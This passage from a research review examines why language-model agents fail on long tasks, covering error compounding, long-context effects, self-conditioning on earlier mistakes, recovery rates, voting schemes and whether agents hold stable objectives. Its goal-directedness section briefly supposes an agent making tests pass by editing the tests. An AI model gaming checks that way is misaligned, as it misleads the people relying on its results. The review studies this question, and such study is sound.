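An agent's history is full of such passages. It may hold an old version of a file, search results for an idea the agent gave up, or a log from a different test. These aren't errors, but they can all mislead the agent. The steep early drop in accuracy also resembles what Nam and colleagues found with wrong answers, where the first one often caused much of the drop. A sudden drop early in a run therefore doesn't show whether the agent's own errors caused it.

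### Agents with long histories

*LOCA-bench* (Zeng, Huang and He, 2026) tested agents on 15 tasks, such as compiling an exam timetable from course pages and emails. The instructions stayed the same as courses and emails were added. The table compares the results with predictions that start from the 8,000-token score and assume a constant error rate per token of material.

| Material to read | Claude Opus 4.5 | Constant rate predicts | GPT-5.2 | Constant rate predicts |
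|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 tokens | 96% | | 72% | |
| 32,000 tokens | 84% | 85% | 60% | 27% |
| 128,000 tokens | 34% | 52% | 39% | 0.5% |
| 256,000 tokens | 15% | 27% | 21% | under 0.01% |

More emails mean more work as well as a longer context, so these drops are weaker evidence of long-context degradation than they look. Compounding alone could account for nearly all of the fall for Claude Opus 4.5. Its 96% success rate is based on 75 runs, three of which failed. If the true rate were 93%, a constant error rate would predict 31% success at 128,000 tokens. GPT-5.2 did far better than a constant error rate predicts, perhaps because it fails some tasks at any size and seldom fails others. Beyond 96,000 tokens, the agents also stopped reading in proportion to the amount of email, making hardly any more tool calls although there was more to find.

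*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) summarizes a study of web agents that comes closer to isolating the effect of a longer history, because the task didn't grow. Success fell from 40–50% to below 10% when the same task came inside a longer history. The agents mostly lost track of what they were supposed to do and repeated themselves.

Shortening an agent's history should show how much a long history harms its performance. *You don't need long context* (Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that summarized their progress whenever the history reached a limit, then continued from the summary. Across six benchmarks and limits from 8,000 to 48,000 tokens, this changed the success rate of Claude Opus 4.5 by between −3.7 and +5.6 percentage points, and that of GPT-5.6 Sol by between −3.3 and +4.4. When the agents summarized after every action, the success rate on 500 real software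 issues went from 70.0% to 70.2% for Claude Opus 4.5 and from 84.4% to 82.4% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Summaries shorten the history and remove most of the record of past errors. If either the length or the errors greatly hurt performance in these tasks, summarizing should have clearly raised scores. But the median history on the software issues was only 32,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 and 18,000 for GPT-5.6 Sol, so a typical run had little length to remove. Summaries also lose information, which could cancel out a gain.

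Agents can also do worse when they have less space for their history. *Towards Reliable Context Compression for Long-Horizon Agents* (2026) reports that success fell as that space shrank, and fell more sharply on longer tasks, even though the agents could look up lost information again. In *EdgeBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 did better over 12-hour runs with a context window of a million tokens than with one of 200,000, leading by 5.8 points after two hours and 4.4 at the end.

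Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, also found that success fell faster with the number of steps when the models had a shortened history, and concluded that the number of steps, not length, causes the decline. That doesn't follow, because a shortened history may also have left out information the models needed. The paper's arithmetic also warrants caution, because it reports an average per-step reliability of 0.61 and projects 42% success over eight steps, but 0.61 to the power of eight is about 2%.

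### A collapse at a certain length

Accuracy can also collapse on tasks only a few hundred symbols long. *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025, since revised) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 on tasks that repeat one simple operation N times. In the letter replacement task, the model moves every letter of a string one place along the alphabet. In the addition task, it adds two N-digit numbers. In the third task, Pauli-string multiplication, which comes from quantum mechanics, it multiplies two rows of symbols position by position, using a small multiplication table, and keeps track of an overall factor. The models had no tools, and an answer counted as correct only if all of it was right.

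If errors at each step were independent and equally likely, accuracy would fall exponentially with N. Hou and colleagues reject this for all 19 combinations of model and task that they fitted. Accuracy stayed nearly perfect on short strings and then collapsed, passing 50% at a length between 7 and 344. They describe the collapse with the formula

success rate = exp(−β₀ × N × α^(N−1)).

Here β₀ is the error rate of a one-step task, and α is the factor by which the error rate grows with each extra step. If α is 1, the curve is the ordinary exponential. The fitted values of α lie between 1.003 and 1.10, which makes a large difference over many steps. With β₀ at 0.1% and α at 1.03, the formula gives the following.

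| Length N | Error rate per step | Whole answer correct | Whole answer correct if α were 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.18% | 97% | 98% |
| 50 | 0.43% | 81% | 95% |
| 100 | 1.9% | 15% | 90% |
| 150 | 8.2% | under 0.001% | 86% |

Three other curves fitted the data about as well as this formula, and one of them, the stretched exponential, fitted best in 14 of the 19 cases. It has the same form as the Weibull curve that Hamilton fitted to METR's data, but its shape parameter has to be above 1 here, whereas Hamilton found values below 1. This may be because strings of the same length are about equally hard, so there is little variation in difficulty to flatten the curve. The choice of curve has little effect on the length at which accuracy passes 50%, which typically differs by 6% between curves.

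The formula ties the error rate to the total length of the task, so every step of a 100-step task has the same 1.9% error rate, including the first. A rate that started low and climbed during the answer could produce the same curve. Scoring the first 20 letters of the 100-letter answers would distinguish the two explanations. In the example, all 20 would be correct in about 97% of answers if the rate climbs along the way, but in only about 69% if the total length sets the rate from the start.

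Self-conditioning within an answer can't explain the collapse either, because it starts only after a first error and so doesn't affect the chance of an answer without errors. But the models answered ten problems in each reply, so an error on one problem could have affected the next. Thinking models may also have made errors in their reasoning that don't show in the final answer.

Hou and colleagues suggest that earlier steps affect later ones, and they offer a model from the physics of magnets in which the correctness of every position influences that of every other. They acknowledge that the model produces the collapse because they let the total influence grow with the square of the length, and that it produces no collapse under the usual scaling. They leave the actual mechanism open.

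One proposed remedy is to split the work. When Gemini 2.5 Pro multiplied Pauli strings in two pieces, the length at which it succeeded half the time rose from about 80 to 136, and with three pieces to 155. If the error rate were constant, splitting would make no difference, because every piece still has to be right. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained less, and under the strictest scoring it often failed to combine correct pieces.

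### Later steps that are harder

A rising error rate can come from the task itself, as in Serval's ledger task. For each of 400 records, Qwen3-8B had to number the record, do a small sum, and report whether the record had appeared before. The rate of first errors in recognizing repeats rose from about 0.2% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it, while the model made no numbering errors in 8,000 steps.

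The model didn't get worse at recognizing repeated records later in the run when the distance between the two records was the same. When a record repeated one from 5 or 40 steps earlier, the model missed 7 of 120 repeats before step 200 and 4 of 100 after it. The extra errors came from repeats 150 or 300 steps apart, which can only occur late in a run, and from new records that the model wrongly called repeats. It made one such false alarm before step 200 and 39 after it, when there were many more old records to confuse with the new one.

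Serval also counted only the steps with no earlier error of any kind in the history. The rate of recognition errors still rose, from 3 in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385. Self-conditioning can't have caused any of these eight errors, though eight is a small sample. Using a larger model also seems to help. After step 173, Qwen3-32B's rate of first errors was about one twenty-eighth of Qwen3-8B's.

The counter also went wrong when Serval inserted irrelevant text before every record. This happened in all 20 runs, while errors in the sums and codes became no more common. The length of the text doesn't seem to be the reason, because a shorter insertion, which listed the codes the model had already seen, made the counter fail sooner, typically at step 18 instead of step 114. A list in the same form but with codes that never occur in the ledger had about the same effect, so relevance doesn't explain it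 either. The layout of the inserted text may be the cause, though the experiment couldn't confirm that.

### One slip, hundreds of wrong lines

With the irrelevant text in place, 63% of the counter values in one set of runs were wrong, although the rate of first errors was only 0.71% per step. Suppose a model makes its first error at that constant rate and then keeps adding 1 correctly to the wrong number. Over 400 steps, about 67% of its values will be wrong, rising from 29% in the first hundred steps to 92% in the last hundred, even though the rate at which it makes mistakes doesn't increase.

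The error also persisted when Serval raised one counter value by 10. About twenty steps later, all 20 runs were still exactly 10 too high. If seeing the error had made new errors more frequent, the gap between the model's count and the true one would have kept changing, perhaps to 9 or 12.

This difference affects how the errors can be fixed. An agent that has carried a wrong value forward must be given the right one, and stating it once may not be enough. A single reminder after the first error kept the counter right to the end in only 4 of 15 runs with irrelevant text. A reminder before every message prevented counter errors in all 20 runs, but when neutral text of the same length replaced it, 19 of 20 runs had errors. A raised rate of new errors would persist even after the current value was corrected, for as long as the old errors remained in the context.

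Replacing wrong totals in the history with right ones removes bad examples but also corrects the value that the model continues from, so it can be hard to tell which change affected accuracy. Sinha and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring each new total against the one before it. Mittal reports that average step accuracy fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last, but the study doesn't separate new errors from earlier ones carried forward, so the drop doesn't show that the models were making mistakes more often.

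### Telling the causes apart

*Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) proposes a control for each source of decline in long tasks, but it groups growing context, changes in the environment and earlier errors as "history dependence". Isolating self-conditioning requires narrower comparisons.

| Possible cause | Comparison to make | If this is the cause | If self-conditioning is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
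| Long-context degradation | Error-free histories of different lengths | More errors after longer histories | No difference |
| Distracting text | Same length and same past errors, with misleading passages replaced by neutral ones | Fewer errors | No difference |
| Harder late steps | The same late step, reached with or without earlier errors in the history | Equally many errors | More errors after earlier errors |
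| Total length of the task | The opening steps of long and short tasks | More errors in long tasks from the start | No difference before the first error |
| A carried-forward wrong value | Each step scored against the value before it | No rise in new errors | New errors become more frequent |
| Differences between tasks | Many runs of one task, with errors planted in some histories | Planted errors have no effect | More errors after planted errors |

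## Do agents recover from errors in realistic tasks?

In ordinary agent work, nobody plants errors in the agent's history or keeps its length fixed. The first question is whether a run can still succeed after an error. If the first error usually ruined the task, compounding would explain most failures, because self-conditioning begins only after an error. The more often agents notice and undo errors, the more their success depends on what happens after the first one.

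Agents often succeed at realistic tasks despite making errors. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye and colleagues, 2026), experts labeled every step of 1,000 runs by five models on four benchmarks. Even in successful runs, 3.8% to 14.0% of the steps were wrong, depending on the benchmark. On τ²-Bench, where agents handle simulated customer-service requests, successful runs averaged 12.6 steps, and 8% of those steps were wrong, or about one per run.

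### What recovery is worth

*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes a run as clean, contaminated by an error, or failed. At each step, a clean run becomes contaminated with probability q. A contaminated run becomes clean again with probability r or fails with probability b. In Miranda's two-state model, a run could keep going off track and recovering indefinitely, but here an uncorrected error eventually ends the run. With the paper's illustrative values of q = 3% and b = 5%, the chance that a run has not failed after 100 steps is as follows.

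| Chance of recovery per step (r) | Not failed after 100 steps |
|---|---|
| 0% | 11% |
| 5% | 31% |
| 20% | 59% |
| 50% | 77% |

The paper concludes that long-run survival depends mainly on recovery, but preventing errors also matters a lot. With r at 5%, halving q raises survival from 31% to 53%, nearly as much as quadrupling r does.

Even with r at 20%, the chance of failing at the next step in this model settles at about 0.55%. The constant failure rate that Ord took as a sign of poor recovery can therefore also occur with good recovery.

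### New faults and consequences

*Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,518 agent runs on software engineering, computer use (tasks in a command-line terminal) and scientific data analysis. The software and computer-use runs came from models such as GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, which are no longer the strongest. A step counted as an error if the agent made a decision that changed something, was wrong given the evidence at the time, and led away from a solution. Two people looked for the first error in each run, and a third settled their disagreements.

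An AI model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, then labeled each of 6,967 mistakes from the software and computer-use runs as either a new fault or a consequence of an earlier mistake. For each consequence, it also named the step that caused it. These are the results for five of the ten families of mistakes.

| Kind of mistake | Share of all mistakes | New faults within that kind |
|---|---|---|
| Action, such as an invalid command | 45.1% | 35% |
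| Planning | 24.0% | 46% |
| Reasoning, such as a false assumption | 10.8% | 69% |
| Tools and environment | 6.9% | 75% |
| Memory | 1.2% | 74% |

Across all ten families, about 45% of the mistakes were new faults. A second model agreed only moderately well with the first on how to sort the mistakes (Cohen's κ of 0.64, where 0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect agreement), so these shares are approximate.

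If an agent wrongly assumes that a software library is installed and its next five commands fail as a result, it has taken six wrong steps but made only one new mistake. New mistakes fell from 58% of wrong steps in the first third of a run to 39% in the last, which is consistent with old mistakes causing more and more wrong steps. The number of new mistakes may not have fallen, because the total number of wrong steps rose as runs went on. If the last third had about one and a half times as many wrong steps as the first, the number of new mistakes would have been the same in both.

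Most consequences don't require self-conditioning. The five commands would fail even if someone deleted the agent's history, because the library would still be missing. But self-conditioning could cause some consequences, such as action errors in which the agent repeats a failed command unchanged. The agent might do that because it still believes the command should work, or because its history contains several such attempts and it continues the pattern. The model that sorted the mistakes would probably classify the repetition as a consequence in both cases.

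Self-conditioning could also produce errors that look new. If an agent makes a careless typo after reading several of its own, the typo would probably count as a new fault because no earlier step made it wrong. The share of errors caused by self-conditioning could therefore be higher or lower than the share counted as consequences of earlier errors.

### Wrong steps come in clusters

In the software runs, a step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In computer use, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. Self-conditioning would make errors cluster like this, but so would the consequences of earlier errors and differences in difficulty.

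The way steps are labeled can also make errors cluster. After an agent makes an error, *AgentProcessBench* counts every later step that depends on it as wrong until the agent corrects the error or moves on to something unrelated. Rahman and colleagues judged each step on the evidence the agent had at the time, which should reduce this problem.

Differences in difficulty alone could produce nearly the same figures as those from the software runs. Suppose 8% of runs had a 50% error rate at every step, the other 92% had a 1% error rate, and no step affected any other. An error would then follow about 3% of correct steps and about 41% of wrong steps.

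In that case, though, the hard runs would go wrong at the first or second step. In the benchmark that Rahman and colleagues built from their data, the median first mistake in failed software runs came around step 14, and the median failed run had 23 steps. So agents typically worked correctly for a while and then made errors close together. The change around the first mistake could have come from the state of the files, the error in the history, or a harder part of the task.

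An older result is ambiguous in the same way. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites data on GPT-4 editing code, where 90.5% of edits eventually succeeded but only 57.2% did after a failed edit. Code that is hard to edit would cause both the first failure and the later ones.

### How failed runs end

In 84.1% of the failed software and computer-use runs (83.5% according to a figure caption in the same paper), the last step looked correct. An error many steps earlier can ruin a run that ends with correct steps. For example, an agent that has edited the wrong file can still test it properly, describe the change accurately and submit the work.

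The 84.1% figure is less striking than it seems, because about 43% of failed runs had no single mistake that the annotators could identify. If the figure includes those runs, about 72% of the failed runs with an identified mistake ended on a correct step. This is evidence against the idea that agents usually keep making errors until the end. But we can infer little from it about the steps between the mistake and the end, because the last step is often something simple, such as submitting the work.

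### Recovery rates

Published recovery rates range from 2% to 74%, largely because studies measure different things. *ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026) ran Qwen3-8B on two tool-use benchmarks and had another AI model, GPT-5.6 Terra, find the wrong steps and decide which ones the agent later repaired. *LH-Bench* (2026) used an AI model to find errors and recoveries in 96 runs in which leading coding agents turned designs into working code. *SecondChance* (2026) has models resume runs from saved points after an error has occurred, and distinguishes correcting that error from recovering completely.

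| Source | Agents and tasks | What the rate measures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Cai | Qwen3-8B, tool use | Wrong steps later repaired | 19% |
| *When to Intervene?* | Several models, web tasks | Errors the agent recovered from without help | 33% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Several models, computer use | Runs that solved the task after a mistake | 19% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Several models, software | Runs that solved the task after a mistake | 72% |
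| *LH-Bench* | Gemini 3.1 Pro, design to code | Errors the agent recovered from | 64% |
| *LH-Bench* | Claude Opus 4.6, design to code | Errors the agent recovered from | 71% |
| *LH-Bench* | GPT-5.2, design to code | Errors the agent recovered from | 74% |
| *SecondChance* | All tested models, three environments | Complete recoveries without help | 2% |

The high recovery rates for leading models are mostly for errors that are easy to notice. In *LH-Bench*, 71% of the errors were failed tool calls, such as timeouts, missing files and denied permissions. Agents recovered from more than 85% of errors when they got precise messages like a compiler's, but from only 17% when the problem was an ambiguous configuration signal.

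Newer models show a similar difference. *ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang et al., 2026) put 14 agents, including Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, into a survival game for seven hours. Nearly all of them eventually got past rejected commands and other obvious setbacks, though some took a long time. MiMo-V2.6-Pro had 468 building sites rejected and only seven accepted.

Five agents built all 37 pieces of the shelter, but two of them, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, then moved on without fitting a door lock. The lock needed only two units of wood and one of stone, and the game's guide explained it on the same page as the shelter. No error message warned the agents that it was missing. This was a single run, so either model might do better in another.

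Feedback from the environment probably also explains much of why agents in Rahman and colleagues' data recovered from errors more often in software (72%) than in computer use (19%). Software agents failed to notice 76% of their first mistakes, but test failures often led them to a working solution anyway. If these recovery rates applied to each error separately, an agent with a 1% error rate per step would succeed half the time on tasks of about 247 steps in software and 85 steps in computer use.

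Solving a task after a mistake doesn't always mean the agent noticed and undid the mistake. In Rahman and colleagues' data, software agents solved the task about 76% of the time whether or not they had noticed their mistake. Computer-use agents solved it 18% of the time when they had noticed their mistake and 16% when they hadn't. Some mistakes may not have affected the outcome, and agents may have fixed others without acknowledging them. Rahman and colleagues call their recovery results "directional" because the samples are small.

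*SecondChance* gives clearer evidence that a task can succeed without a repair. In AppWorld, one of its three environments, 40 of the 84 runs that succeeded left the original error in place. Complete recovery without help was rare, and no model managed it in more than 21% of runs in any one environment. With a repair plan, models corrected the error in 11% of runs and recovered completely in 5%. The best result in a single environment was 34%, by GPT-6.1-sol. Agents evidently have trouble carrying out repairs even when told what to repair.

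Li and Cai's figure of 19% depends on how well GPT-5.6 Terra can find errors. Rahman and colleagues tested how well six other leading models could find the first mistake in a run, and the best chose the right step in 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed computer-use runs. If Terra marks correct steps as errors, the measured recovery rate will be too low, because the agent has no reason to repair those steps.

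When agents recover, they usually do so quickly. *When to Intervene?* reports a median of two steps from error to recovery, although some recoveries took 48 steps on web tasks and 78 on desktop tasks. An agent that recovers in two steps has little time to do further damage, but the error normally remains in its history.

A low error rate and good recovery don't always go together. *Evaluating Long-Horizon Reasoning and Self-Correction in Large Language Models* (Schweim and Ahmad, 2026) tested ten models on extending a program step by step, with one chance to fix the code after a failed test. GPT-5 got furthest and recovered most often, but some smaller models recovered well without getting very far.

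### Failures that resemble self-conditioning

Sinha and colleagues looked for self-conditioning in realistic tasks by reading other researchers' notes on failed agent runs. They counted a failure as resembling self-conditioning if the notes described the agent repeating its earlier mistakes until the run failed. Such cases made up about 20% of failures in GAIA (questions that require web searches and other tools), 48% in ALFWorld (household tasks in a text-based simulation) and 33% in WebShop (simulated online shopping).

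They warn that judging whether a step in these tasks is correct is subjective, and give this as a reason to rely on controlled experiments. The cause of the repetition is also hard to infer. In one of their WebShop examples, the agent endlessly rewords its search and pages through irrelevant results. It may be copying its earlier failed searches, or it may not know what else to try, in which case deleting the old searches from its history could make it start the same loop again. The percentages show that repeated mistakes are common in failed runs, but not how many of those runs would have succeeded with a cleaner history.

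### Training agents to recover

Li and Cai also trained agents to recover. Their method finds places where two runs of the same task diverge and lead to different results, or where one run loops. It then restores the environment to a saved point, adds a hint from a stronger model about what to reconsider, and lets the agent continue. The agent learns from the result with the hint removed, so that it can recover without one. As with DAgger, the training covers situations that the agent's own errors led to.

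The trained agents had the best average results in Li and Cai's comparison, and did better than several of the other methods in most domains. This suggests that many errors in these tasks are repairable and that agents can learn to repair more of them. The results don't show why the errors happened. The old errors stay in the history during training, so an agent may learn to undo their effects, to avoid repeating them, or both. Comparing how often the agent makes *new* errors after an error-filled history, before and after training, would help to distinguish the two.

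*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lets agents go back to an earlier checkpoint. The system restores both the agent's history and its environment, and passes on information from the failed attempt. Success rates rose in tests with several models.

The reset undoes damage to the files and removes the record of the errors, and either change could have helped. Pakhomov and colleagues' experiment suggests that the history and the environment need to match, since agents did worse when their history showed a correct value but the database still held the wrong one. To test whether the errors in the history matter separately, Zhuang and colleagues could restore the environment in two groups of runs, giving agents in one group the full record of the failed attempt and agents in the other only a short note about what had happened.

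### A million steps without an error

Another remedy is to divide a task into very small steps and give each one to a fresh agent. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) does this with the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. The system, MAKER, gives each move to a separate agent and collects answers until one leads by a set number of votes. It also discards answers that show signs of being unreliable. MAKER completed the 20-disk puzzle without an error.

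The arithmetic of voting shows how this is possible. Suppose each answer is correct with probability p, and there is only one possible wrong answer. The chance that the wrong answer wins the vote is

1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k).

With p = 0.99, each extra vote of lead makes a wrong result about 99 times less likely.

| Lead needed (k) | Chance of a wrong move | Chance of completing all 1,048,575 moves |
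|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
| 2 | 1 in about 9,800 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in about 970,000 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in about 96 million | 98.9% |
| 5 | 1 in about 9.5 billion | 99.99% |

A lead of four takes only about four answers per move on average, because the answers nearly always agree.

Voting works only if the model's answers to the same question are at least partly independent. Suppose that on one move in 10,000, the model gives the same wrong answer 60% of the time. These moves would barely change its average error rate, but the puzzle would contain about 105 of them, and with a required lead of four votes (k = 4), the wrong answer would win about 84% of the time on each. The system would almost certainly fail, and a larger k would make failure more likely. MAKER's success therefore suggests that there were very few moves on which the model usually gave the same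 wrong answer.

Voting helped much less in Sinha and colleagues' running-sum task, where having Gemma3-12B answer several times at each turn and keeping the most common answer improved its performance only slightly. If its errors had been independent, a majority vote among nine answers would have cut a 5% error rate to about 0.003%. The small gain suggests that the answers often shared an error, perhaps because they all came from the same model reading the same history.

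Choosing between whole runs has a similar limit, since it can't help when every run fails. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model to recognize errors and used it to pick the best of several runs. This raised success on Terminal-Bench 2.0 to 90.2%, compared with 81.8% for a single run by Claude Opus 4.6, but success on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 75.6% to 78.0%.

Fresh agents rule out self-conditioning because they don't see earlier wrong answers. If a wrong move won a vote, the error would carry forward because the next agent would start from the wrong arrangement of disks, but that agent would see no pattern of errors to continue. Fresh agents also avoid the effects of a long or distracting history.

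We can't tell from MAKER's success which of these benefits mattered. Fresh agents alone wouldn't have been enough if each had a 1% error rate, because they would have had only a 50% chance of getting through 69 moves. Voting might have prevented self-conditioning even in a single agent that kept its full history, since hardly any errors would have entered that history. A more informative test would leave out voting and compare an agent that has already made errors with fresh agents that start from the same arrangements of disks.

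The Towers of Hanoi is also unusually easy to divide into steps. A simple rule determines each move from the arrangement of the disks and the previous move, so an agent needs no other memory, and it is easy to tell when two answers agree. In a software project, someone first has to decide what the steps are, and two correct edits may look very different. Reasoning and planning errors made up 46% of first mistakes in Rahman and colleagues' data. If an agent plans the wrong steps, voting on each one will help it carry them out more reliably but won't correct the plan.

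## What would each explanation imply about whether an agent has a stable objective?

The agents that solved the million-move puzzle each made one move and stopped. They didn't need an objective that lasted longer than that, because the program around them kept the work directed at solving the puzzle. An ordinary agent has to work towards the same objective for hundreds of steps, and the way it fails might show whether its objective stays the same.

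A *stable objective* is an aim that persists through a run, guides the agent's choices in unfamiliar situations, and brings the agent back to it when something diverts it. For example, if an agent is told to make a program run faster and has that as a stable objective, it will still be working on speed at step 200. It will find another way to time the program if its usual tool is missing, and redo its improvement if someone reverts the file. The aim may come from the user's instructions or from training, and it may last for only one run.

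A footnote in *Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) defines a belief as a part of an agent's internal state that depends heavily on what the agent has observed. It defines a desire as a part that doesn't depend on those observations but still carries a lot of information about what the agent will do. For self-conditioning, the question is then whether old errors in the history change only the agent's beliefs and skill, or also whatever functions as a desire.

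### Failing at an aim and lacking one

A low score can't show that an agent lacks an aim, because the agent may be trying and not be good enough. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, deal with this by comparing what a model achieves with what it could achieve if it used all its abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (best result within its abilities − random result).

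Suppose a model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Random choices give 15 cm on average, and the model's towers average 17.1 cm. If it measures blocks well enough that it could average 18 cm, its score is 0.7. If it measures so badly that it could average at most 17.1 cm, its score is 1 for the same towers.

Everitt and colleagues estimated what a model could do by testing it on each part of the task separately. For example, they recorded its errors at measuring single blocks and simulated how tall its towers would be with errors of that size. Most of the eight models they tested, all from early 2025 or before, fell short of full goal-directedness on some task, often because they stopped measuring too soon. Each measurement had a random error of about 10%, so the models needed to take several, but they took fewer when measuring was part of a larger job than when it was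 the whole job. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote in its reasoning that it should probably measure them several times, and then continued without measuring them again.

In another task, the environment replaced a fifth of the model's actions with random ones and added an irrelevant Wikipedia passage to a fifth of its messages. No model did this task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close to what their abilities allowed. At least by this measure, they had the aim even though they failed to achieve it.

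Everitt and colleagues point out that the measure covers only the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early may be only weakly directed at building a tall tower, or a habit of brevity learned in training may be competing with that goal.

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, looked for the same distinction inside a model. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, had to reach a goal square in a grid with walls. The researchers trained a separate small network to read the model's internal activations and reconstruct the model's map of the grid, with the positions of the model, the walls and the goal. These decoded maps had roughly 70 to 75% of squares right. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid would have been correct if the decoded map had been the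 real one.

More than half of the mistakes are therefore consistent with an agent that was heading for the goal with an inaccurate map. Some of the matches must be chance, since two of the four directions are often equally good on an open grid. The model's moves also fitted the real grid slightly better than the decoded map, so the decoded map can't be exactly the one the model was using. Changing the activations at a single layer did not change the model's moves, so it is unclear whether the decoded map influenced them at all.

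Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, doubt that any such measure can be objective. They use a common example, a mouse in a maze that may or may not want cheese. If the maze contains no cheese, wandering at random is as good a strategy as any, so we can't tell from the mouse's behavior whether it wants cheese. If there is cheese, a mouse that runs to it may want that piece, any cheese, or just an end to its hunger. For every description of a goal, there is a more detailed one that predicts the same behavior so far.

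Agents raise the same problem. The goals "make the tests pass" and "make the tests pass without editing the tests" lead to the same actions until editing the tests becomes the easier way to make them pass. This is a good reason to distrust any claim to have found *the* goal of an agent. Choosing between two stated goals is less of a problem, since an experimenter can build a situation in which they lead to different actions.

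### What a constant failure rate leaves open

Three hypothetical agents each have a 1% chance per step of going wrong permanently. The first has a fixed aim but sometimes makes an error it can't recover from. The second has no overall aim, only learned responses, such as opening the file when a test fails, editing the file once it is open, and rerunning the test after an edit. At each step, it has a 1% chance of giving the wrong response. The third starts with the right aim but has a 1% chance at each step of switching permanently to a different one, such as tidying the code.

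A constant failure rate fits an agent that pursues a stable objective with unreliable skill, one that has no objective, and one that loses its objective at random. All three have the same success curve. The failure rate measures only how often runs go off course, not which direction they take when they do.

An agent that fails to learn as it works could still have a stable objective, so a constant failure rate within single tasks would be stronger evidence about learning than about objectives. Ord thought a constant rate would be surprising in a reasoning agent, and people usually get better at a task with practice. METR's data can't establish that the rate is constant within single tasks.

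In Arghal and colleagues' data, the model's errors tended in a particular direction. In one version of their grid, a key lay on the floor but there was no door for it to open. The model reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, so the key hardly affected its success rate. Yet it picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. It made few wrong moves, though, and some would have led towards the key by chance. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress during training, since keys usually mean progress in games. That looks more like a learned response than a second objective, but neither would have shown up in the success rate.

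Ord's other inference, that agents recover poorly from mistakes, is more directly relevant because an agent with a stable objective would try to correct course. If agents seldom recover, that counts somewhat against their having a stable objective, but how much depends on whether they notice their mistakes. In Rahman and colleagues' software runs, agents noticed only 24% of first mistakes. An agent that noticed all its mistakes at that rate and repaired 90% of the ones it noticed would repair only about 22% overall, even if its objective were stable.

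The fair test of whether an agent has a stable objective is therefore what it does about errors it knows of, but even then it may fail to fix them because it lacks the skill. In *SecondChance*, some models rarely corrected an error even with a repair plan. They may not have had a stable objective, but it seems more likely that the repairs were too hard for them.

Persistence can mislead in the other direction, by making an agent seem more committed to a goal than it is. Everitt and colleagues had models build a tower of 15 blocks that fell down partway through, and took the tendency to start again as a sign of goal-directedness. They also counted how often models measured a block before settling on an answer, but warn that a model can get stuck in a loop of repeated output, which would also raise the count. Similarly, an agent that retries a rejected command a hundred times may be strongly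 committed to its goal or not committed at all.

### An actor inferred from the history

Self-conditioning looks like more direct evidence about objectives than error compounding, because it concerns what happens during a run. On the role-play reading, the model infers from the text so far what kind of actor is producing it, and continues as that actor would. Its aim then stays stable only as long as the text keeps implying the same kind of actor.

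Andreas uses a toy experiment to show how this could arise. He invented an encyclopedia with three equal groups of authors. A-type authors believe one set of statements, B-type authors believe another, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article lists statements that its author believes, without labelling the author's type. After training a small language model on 10,000 of these articles, Andreas could identify the author's type from the model's internal state at the fifth token with 98% accuracy. When he set that state to its average for A-type articles, the model produced A-type statements 89% of the time. As it generated each article, the model came to represent a particular type of author and produced statements that author would believe, but it had no consistent set of beliefs across articles.

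An inferred author can change abruptly. If the sets of A and B statements are equally large and don't overlap, four A statements in a row make it 94% likely that the author is A-type, but a single B statement then rules that out.

Models can infer goals in the same way. Andreas describes a test in which models answered questions that many people get wrong, using prompts that contained no information about the questions. The models answered truthfully about 38% of the time with an ordinary prompt, 58% when the prompt presented the answers as the careful work of a "Professor Smith", and less than 20% when it contained conspiracy theories.

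Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, apply the idea to chatbots. The opening prompt sketches a character, and the conversation extends or overwrites the sketch. They compare the model to an improvising performer who hasn't settled on a part, and illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A person picks an object at the start, but a chatbot only gives answers consistent with its earlier ones, without picking one. If the player gives up, asks for the object, and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits all the answers equally well. An agent's aim might likewise be limited by the history without ever having been chosen.

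Sinha and colleagues cite findings that larger models shift more in personality over long conversations, and suggest that in their running-sum task the models drift towards a personality that makes errors.

To see how strong such an effect could be, suppose a model treats the author of its history as either reliable, with a 1% error rate, or unreliable, with a 50% error rate. It initially assigns a 99% probability to the author being reliable.

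| History so far | Chance that the author is reliable | Expected error rate at the next step |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 99% | 1.5% |
| One error | 66% | 17% |
| Two errors | 4% | 48% |
| One error, then five correct steps | 98% | 1.8% |

The main attraction of the role-play reading is that it explains self-conditioning without any special mechanism, as a by-product of training to continue text.

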